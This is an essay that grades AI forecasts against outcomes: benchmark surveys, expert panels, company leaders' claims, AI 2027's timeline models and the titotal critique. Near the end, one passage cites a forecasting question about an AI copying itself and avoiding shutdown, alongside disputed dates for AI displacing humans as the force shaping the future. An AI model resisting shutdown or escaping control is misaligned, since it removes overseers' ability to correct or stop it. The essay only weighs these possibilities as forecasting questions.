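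Three questions are too few to show much about anyone's skill. If the median for chemical and biological risks had been 32% instead of 30%, the score would have been just under 0.25, which is the score for answering 50% to every question. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% had been the correct probabilities, the expected score would have been about 0.226, only slightly better than that.

The reasons people gave for the 30% are more informative than the score. Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach the high rating by helping experts develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted the second, but Epoch AI thinks it happened with GPT-5.2.

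### Revenue and public concern

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, or 1.9 times as much. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. At that rate it would have passed $16 billion in early August 2025, so the forecast was about five months too slow.

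Respondents made the opposite mistake about public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to around 0.6%. The forecast was 1.4 percentage points too high. It was also more than three times the outcome, which makes it a bigger miss than the revenue forecast when measured as a ratio. The ratio is less reliable here because there is no reason to think public concern grows exponentially, and because so few people give this answer that small changes in a poll can shift the ratio considerably. Even so, respondents expected concern to rise about fivefold over the year, and it rose by about half.

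About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, so graders can check those too:

| Question | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal. But everyone who answered a given question was forecasting the same outcome, so the intervals cover only seven events. People judged their uncertainty fairly well on most benchmarks but were much too sure about revenue.

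### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025, is less dominated by people who expect AGI soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel's four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, contrary to the popular idea that economists are sceptical and AI company staff are optimistic.

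The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. Some of that rise may come from corrections to the test, which raised scores across the board, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A test with wrong answers in its key has a ceiling below 100%, so a forecast for the old version isn't quite comparable with a score on the new one. But AI already scored about 40% on the old version by the end of 2025, which was higher than Todd had expected for the end of 2026.

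The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved all three. The forecasts were clearly too low, but a few problems account for much of the gap.

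Panellists forecasting METR's time horizon could start from a current figure of about 1.5 hours, the length of task that the best model could do at an 80% success rate when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast and, on a logarithmic scale, covered about 90% of the growth that experts had expected over more than eight months.

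The longer-range forecasts on the same measure now look slow too. Experts expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 135 to 210 days, the range Greenblatt gave for the 50% horizon, AI would reach eight hours six to ten months after May 2026.

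Revenue also grew faster than the superforecasters expected. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 predicted too little, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Some of the panel's best-known numbers depend on the panel's own later opinions. Members forecast whether the average panellist in 2030 would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and the average expert gave "rapid" a 23% chance. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that this was a prediction of how panellists would answer rather than a probability of rapid progress itself, and the institute revised its wording. Similarly, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100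 that AGI exists, and if so, they expected this by 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. A vote is a practical way to settle a vague question, but forecasters then have to predict how panellists will vote as well as how AI will develop.

### Why superforecasters did worse on AI

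Superforecasters earned the name by predicting world events, mostly in geopolitics, and their skill seems to have carried over only partly to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had an answer by mid-2025, and it reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, however, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, while experts gave it 24.6%.

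Forecasters in that tournament expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about every technology. Open Philanthropy had examined an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, which offered cash prizes, and found that its forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust for news. This works well for questions such as whether a government will fall this year, but badly when a score that has been near zero for years is about to rise steeply. Todd describes making a version of this mistake in his own forecasts in early 2025. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise from a low start, where going from 2% to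 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Superforecasters have since revised their views more than experts have. On a ten-point scale of AI's importance by 2040, where electricity is an 8, superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's hardly changed.

### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

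In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The median forecast was therefore a wait of about 29 years, about 17 times the actual 21 months. Todd adds that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

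LEAP's experts had come closer by summer 2025. In *Wave 2* (2025), their median probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar numbers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

In their written arguments, forecasters with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year or a year and a half. Some of those with low estimates noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts such a proof would need. One expert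 cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before the proof, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off", but his score and the experts' could still be excellent. The question counts as "yes" only if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution. For work done jointly by people and AI, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without it. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If it says nothing until then, the 2027 question will be scored "no" and the experts' 10% will earn a Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.81 if it confirms the proof earlier. Some panellists kept their numbers low because of this delay, so their forecasts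 were partly about how long the institute would take to confirm a solution.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders and their critics rarely give probabilities, so a grader has to supply one. The grader can treat both sides equally by reading any firm statement as 90% confidence. The statement then gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Who | Statement | Deadline | Result |
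|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will be writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | DeepMind and its partners may solve a Millennium problem | July 2026 | Wrong, but OpenAI solved it about two months later |
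| Gary Marcus, critic of AI hype | No AI will solve more than four of a set of agreed tasks | End of 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus | A forecast of major AI mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None given | Wrong |

Amodei's prediction scores 0.81. *2025 in AI predictions* and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) count it as a miss, as does Greenblatt. A more generous grader could point to the large share of code AI was writing at Anthropic, but Amodei didn't limit his claim to Anthropic.

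Marcus scores 0.01 for the tasks, which came from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor thought AI could perhaps manage one of them, on reading comprehension, by the end of 2025. Marcus was therefore comfortably right, and he had added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI reliably solved none. His "pure fantasy" remark was about a forecast that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made in July 2025. Todd considers Schmidt one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics. If "pure fantasy" means a chance of 10% or less, Marcus scores at least 0.81 for it, as badly as Amodei did on code. Marcus also predicted that domestic robots would be all demonstration and very little product in 2026, which can be graded at the end of December.

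Todd concludes that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months. That error is small in months, but it means waiting up to three times as long as they predicted. It is still much smaller than the error of the AI researchers who expected to wait until 2054.

Todd claims that almost everyone underestimated AI. Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found that nine overestimated it and only one, her own, underestimated it. Both can be right, because they looked at different people. Todd relied mainly on surveys, in which everyone answers the same question. Taylor collected striking public statements, and she points out that people who make bold predictions about next year tend to expect a lot from AI. The AI Forecast Ledger has the same problem because it collects the loudest claims. Only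 one of its five settled forecasts, the Olympiad gold medal, came true.

The date of the assessment also matters. Taylor was judging what AI had done by the end of 2025, while Todd could also count most of 2026. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. This didn't happen, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36. But McLau was nine months too early, while the typical AI researcher was 28 years too late.

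### Eight years of annual predictions

The State of AI Report's record goes back to predictions made in 2018, further than the others, and includes 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its team never edits the wording of a prediction after publication. Since the team gives no probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check its calibration. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, which would be excellent if the team thought each event was about as likely as not, but poor if it was confident in all of them.

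The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison. Many of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing within a year, and anyone could get a high score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The argument is good, but readers can't tell how unlikely each event seemed at the time without the team's probabilities.

The record varies a lot by subject. For predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the team scored 75% on what companies would build and do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The last two subjects had only four predictions each.

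Most misses were too early rather than wrong in direction. In 2018 the team predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. One of the worst recent misses was wrong in direction, when the team expected investment in humanoid robots to fade and it kept growing. The latest grades, for ten predictions made in 2025, include two full hits, the fewest of any year, and five partial hits.

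### Which numbers were too low, and which too high

| Group | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue, Cybench, OSWorld, biological risk | Public concern, SWE-bench Verified |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath, hard programming, Millennium problems | |
| Superforecasters | Revenue, Olympiad gold, Millennium problems | Climate technology |
| The public | FrontierMath, time horizon, Millennium problems | |
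| AI researchers, December 2024 | Major open problems in mathematics | |
| Todd | FrontierMath, hard programming, Millennium problems | Possibly revenue |
| Company leaders | | AI-written code, agents at work, AI smarter than any human |
| Marcus | Mathematics | |
| State of AI Report | Investment in humanoid robots | Speed of deals and political change |

The table lists the Millennium forecasts as too low because of what AI has done, regardless of the official scoring. The empty cells offer little reassurance, because many of the panel's questions about jobs, medicine and the wider economy run to 2030 or 2040, and experts are most likely to have expected too much on those questions. Todd says that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

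The one possible exception on revenue is Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026. In October he thought it might be too high, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone would roughly reach it if their combined revenue kept growing until December at its January-to-August rate.

Revenue is some evidence against the view that AI is impressive in tests but slow to become useful. People who expected very fast progress predicted most of the benchmarks well but expected only about half of the actual sales. However, sales can grow quickly when a few companies spend heavily, while the predicted shifts in public opinion and the use of agents in the workforce depended on many more people changing what they thought or did. Forecasts of those shifts were too high, even when they came from people who had been too cautious about the technology.

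## What a track record can and cannot show

Clara Collier found parts of AI 2027 implausible, but she became less sure of that judgment after rereading the 2021 story by its lead author, Kokotajlo, because he had been right about so much. When she asked him how much his record should increase a reader's trust in him, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

A forecaster's past successes are a reason to trust their current forecasts only if several conditions hold. There must be more successes than luck would explain, even after allowing for the fact that people usually hear of forecasters because they were right. The forecaster must also have done better than a simple rule would have. The reasons they were right must still apply, and the questions already resolved must be relevant to the ones still open.

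### How many tests are in 35 claims

The 35 claims Spicer graded from Kokotajlo's story were not independent tests. The claims that hype would build, that people would pay to talk to chatbots and that revenue would cover training costs all depended on language models continuing to improve quickly. If progress had stalled in 2022, most of these claims would have failed together. Kokotajlo also wrote each year as if his predictions for the previous one had come true, which made the claims more dependent on one another.

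Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would measure a forecaster's success rate equally precisely. For n claims with an average correlation of r between each pair, it is:

*effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If r is 0, the success of one claim gives no information about the others. If r is 1, they all succeed or fail together. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which shrinks in proportion to n when claims are independent. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, which has the same effect as having fewer claims. With 35 claims and an illustrative correlation of 0.3:

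35 ÷ (1 + 34 × 0.3) = 35 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 3.1

If the correlation between the story's claims is 0.3, together they amount to about three independent tests. At 0.1, they would amount to about eight. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Adding more claims of the same kind hardly helps, since at 0.3 even a story with 1,000 claims would be worth only 3.3 independent ones.

Kokotajlo was completely right on 54% of his claims. The standard error of that figure (roughly, how far luck would typically move it) would be 8 percentage points with 35 independent claims and 28 with three.

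The shared assumption was itself a prediction, though, and a good one for 2021, so Kokotajlo deserves credit for one large success rather than many small ones. His record is weaker on claims that did not depend on that assumption, which provide separate evidence. He was wrong about chip factories and about AI propaganda splitting the internet. He foresaw the fight between the United States and China over chips, but expected it two years later than it happened.

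The same problem affects surveys. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. A respondent who correctly guessed the general pace of progress in 2025 could do well on several questions.

With so few tests, luck matters a lot. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares someone who knows the true probability of every event with someone who is always 10 percentage points off. Suppose each event has a 50% chance. The first person says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time. The second says 40% or 60% and gets either 0.16 or 0.36, which averages 0.26. The worse forecaster gets the better score about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400. Over three questions, the worse forecaster wins half the time, because two lucky outcomes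 out of three are enough.

### The best of 200

If 200 people with no forecasting skill each make 20 predictions with an even chance of being right, they will get 10 right on average. Any one of them has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, but there is a 69% chance that at least one of the 200 will. That person may become well known for being right at least 80% of the time, but would still get only 10 of the next 20 right on average. If the predictions are so closely related that each record amounts to three independent tests, about 25 of the 200 will have a perfect record.

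Picking the forecaster with the best record can mislead even when some forecasters are better than others. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament in which 300 people gave probabilities for 100 events. Their typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate person. The most accurate people never won, because they gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters' scores varied more, and a few of them outscored the most accurate people because their errors happened to be in the direction of what occurred.

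In Aldous's simulation, the best forecasters won more often when even they were off by 10 or 15 points, though still less often than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that forecasters' mistakes are independent, whereas real forecasters share evidence and often err in the same direction. But some skill does last, and Aldous quotes research on geopolitical tournaments in which the top performers stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

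Most failed predictions about AI are forgotten. Taylor's collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, by the end of 2025. The best score she cites is 37.2%. Someone else predicted that within six months there would be a small model with GPT-4's abilities and effectively unlimited memory. If either prediction had come true, people might now cite it as proof of foresight.

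Kokotajlo told Collier that the "sensible moderates" had been getting AI wrong for a decade. He said one of the people who had been most right was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. He said Dario Amodei had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now, but argued that far fewer people had made that mistake than had dismissed AGI as science fiction. This is the right kind of comparison because it counts the failures on both sides. But it relies on Kokotajlo's memory of who said what, and Legg's date has not yet passed.

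Difficulty ratings help separate skill from selection. If each of the 20 predictions had a 20% chance of coming true by luck, the best of the 200 people would typically get about nine right. The chance that any of them would get 16 right is about 1 in 360,000, if the predictions were independent. Kokotajlo's successes were not that unlikely, because the claims that earned him points had a typical difficulty of 2.5 out of 5. But few people published a comparable story in 2021, so he had far fewer than 200 direct rivals.

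A better test of skill is to choose the forecaster first and then look at new predictions. Kokotajlo's story had already won him admirers when he entered the 2025 survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) compares the answers given before OpenAI announced o3 with those given afterwards, when people knew more. Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall but, according to the AI Futures Project, eighth among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. This is better evidence of skill than a success noticed only afterwards, although it covers a single year and a few related questions.

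A forecaster can rank highly and still make large errors. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, found in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. For 2026 she gave an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May and that Claude Fable finished another in June, in about 50 hours. This miss alone is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should get about one in five predictions made at 80% wrong.

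### Competing with a straight line

A forecaster can be accurate and still do no better than a simple rule. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts on 38 settled questions with two such rules. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. They did far better than educated members of the public, so beating the public is a weak test of skill.

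Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median was more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have worked poorly for AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

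The same score can look good or unremarkable depending on the baseline. MacKay won a mathematics department's tournament for forecasting the 2010 football World Cup with an average of 0.298 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score, where lower is better. Giving every result an equal chance would have scored 0.333, and using historical frequencies would have scored 0.327. The runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, scored 0.300. MacKay's score was therefore about 10% better than equal chances but less than 1% better than the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck, since a convincing margin would have been about 0.02.

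The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a similar test for AI. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026, the index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so at that rate it would have reached about 169.5 after a year. She predicted 169. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about five points above both figures. Cotra was sensible to trust the trend, but this forecast gives no reason to prefer her judgement to simply extrapolating it.

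A forecaster who extrapolates still has to choose which trend to extend. Kokotajlo made this point to Collier about economic growth, which looks steady over recent decades, but over a much longer period the growth rate itself has risen. His 2021 predictions about the size of models extended trends in published work, including Cotra's. Many readers were not following those trends, but people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the story seemed about right. A well-informed insider is therefore a fairer baseline for the story than Isaac Asimov, to whom Spicer compared him.

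Kokotajlo's advantage may not last if it came from watching the right trends before most people did. Thousands of people now follow METR's time horizons, and a forecaster who extends the same graph has no advantage over them.

### Right about agents, wrong about their training

For 2025, Kokotajlo predicted AI agents that could use a computer, browse the internet, work for long periods and talk to their users. Such agents did appear that year. In his story, companies created them by combining language models with the game-playing AI of the 2010s, training the models on many games, including Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another.

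Kokotajlo told Collier that this part was "totally wrong". Companies instead trained their models on mathematics, coding and web research using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. He correctly predicted that companies would combine the two technologies, but he was wrong about how they would do it.

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, although its opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine. Cicero did not lead to general agents. A grader who looked only at outcomes could mark the predictions about both Diplomacy and agents as successes without noticing that the supposed link between them had failed.

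The cause matters for the next forecast. Two people could both have been right that agents would arrive in 2025 and still have disagreed about what those agents would do well. Someone who believed the story would expect early agents to be skilled negotiators, because Diplomacy rewards persuasion and long-term planning. Someone who knew how companies really trained agents would expect the fastest progress on tasks with answers that are easy to check. A computer can often check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code at once, while a Diplomacy player may not know for hours whether a move was good.

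Kokotajlo's prediction of a politically divided internet raises the same issue. In the story, AI drives people apart by making censorship and personalised propaganda easier. A generous grader might give partial credit because some users left Twitter for rival sites after Elon Musk bought it. Kokotajlo did not claim the credit, partly because the division had gone less far than he predicted, and he agreed that it "didn't need the technological push".

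Some of his other predictions came from reasoning that is easier to trust. He expected language models to write notes to themselves before answering, and then several models to work together and check one another's work, because each seemed the obvious next step once the previous one worked. Companies later built both. But he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, so these successes are stronger evidence that he can predict the order of developments than that he can predict their timing.

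### Different timelines, similar scores

Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for machines that outdo people at every task, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. The AI Futures Project observed that this accuracy would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But people who expected such machines later forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the accuracy doesn't favor 2030 over a later date.

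Epoch AI compared scores on the benchmark questions, where higher was better. Respondents with timelines of 2030 or earlier averaged −0.014, and those with later timelines averaged +0.059. The medians were +0.023 and +0.088. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so these gaps are tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a difference in averages at least this large 39% of the time. The result gives no reason to prefer the short timelines, but it doesn't prove that the groups were equally skilled, especially since everyone forecast the same five related benchmarks.

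People with short timelines tended to expect higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline if they think benchmarks measure little of what AI needs to replace workers. Epoch AI gives the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example.

AI 2027, which Lifland co-wrote, first estimates when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench's machine learning problems, and then how long it will take to close the remaining gaps between those problems and real research. The problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while a real project may involve millions of lines of code. Someone who thinks the gaps are small will see a high score as a sign that automated research is near.

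In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, and estimates that AI doing all the world's remote work would earn about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue continued its exponential growth, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. This gives a median of about 20 years until full automation, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

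A high benchmark score does little to decide between Lifland's view and Erdil's. Suppose Lifland's view gives a certain score a 60% chance and Erdil's gives it 50%. If AI reaches that score, someone who thought the two views equally likely should raise the probability of Lifland's only from 50% to about 55% (60 ÷ 110), even if the score greatly surprised the public. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) questions even GDPval, a benchmark for which hundreds of experts helped OpenAI write realistic job tasks.

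### Evidence that could separate them

Better evidence would be an outcome that only one side expects. Erdil wrote in April 2025 that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year or more for eight years. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has since grown much faster than that. This counts against an early slowdown, although two companies are not the whole industry. From $105 billion in August, revenue would still have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion, so the slowdown he expects could easily still happen before then.

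Revenue per chip may be a sharper test. Erdil calculated that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 (then a standard Nvidia AI chip) or equivalent, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise until AI had automated much of the economy. Someone who expects AI to replace highly paid engineers within a few years should expect revenue per chip to rise substantially before then. A chip shortage could also raise the figure, so a grader would need to allow for changes in price.

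The most direct test is whether AI can speed up its own development without a matching increase in chips. Erdil thinks that a shortage of chips for experiments would soon hold back even a huge number of automated researchers. He gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its historical rate, which is far short of a tenfold speedup. That estimate fits the early part of Lifland's story, but it is also consistent with Erdil's.

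Disagreements about the more distant future are even harder to settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on existential risk.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and asked them to find questions that would change their minds. After eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best questions that could be settled by 2030 was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being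 shut down. Participants' estimates implied that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of worried and sceptical participants.

Twenty such questions would not close the whole gap, because their answers are probably correlated and nobody knows how strongly. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities was not a strong test either, since both groups already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

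## Revising by re-estimating a model's inputs

A forecaster who calculates a date from separate estimates can revise the forecast before that date arrives. If new evidence changes one estimate, such as how fast AI's abilities are growing, the forecaster recalculates the date. The AI Futures Project has worked this way since April 2025 and has published many of its inputs, so outsiders can check which inputs changed and how much each change affected the date.

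The medians of its two longest-serving forecasters first moved later and then earlier:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
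| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because the group said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

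### From a 15-minute task to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two models to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their full definition requires that a company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler model extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can do. In March 2025 the best AI could do 15-minute tasks at an 80% success rate, and the forecasters estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. They then had to choose the task length that a superhuman coder must be able to handle. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, while Lifland chose 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and the people who set the human times were not top experts.

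They also had to choose a curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" curve they used, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave each curve a probability of 40% to 50%, and gave 10% to a curve that slows down. Counting a work-year as 2,000 hours, their central inputs give these waits:

| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
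| Task length required | 1.5 months | 10 years |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | about 10 | about 16 |
| Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

With Lifland's inputs, the choice of curve changed the wait by three years. The model then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released, and shortened the total because AI would speed up AI research in the meantime. The simulation repeated this calculation many times with inputs drawn from the forecasters' ranges. The median for Lifland's inputs was August 2027, only 29 months after the starting point.

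The second model, which starts from the RE-Bench machine learning problems, adds up a series of delays. Lifland's included 18 months for AI to progress to month-long tasks, six months for it to learn to work without ready-made tests, and 5.5 months for difficulties he hadn't thought of. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months for that last item. Their median from this model was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

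Adding up the median delays gives too short a total. Lifland's range for making the AI fast and cheap ran from 1 to 48 months, with a median of 6.9, so a very long delay can add years while a very short one can save only a few months. This is why the group distinguishes the median of its simulations from the date it gets by setting every input to its median.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who posts as titotal published a long examination of the code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

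*4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months*

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if an AI can be better than people at tasks of every length, because METR's definition gives such an AI an infinite horizon. Lifland also argued that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. On starting horizons of nanoseconds, he said that anyone who lowers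 the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable.

That answers the nanosecond example, but it also means that two of the model's inputs depend on each other, so users can't safely change only one. The argument from infinite horizons shows that growth must speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speedup has started. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial only when AI could do tasks that take weeks or months. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier for language models at all, because the models have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from.

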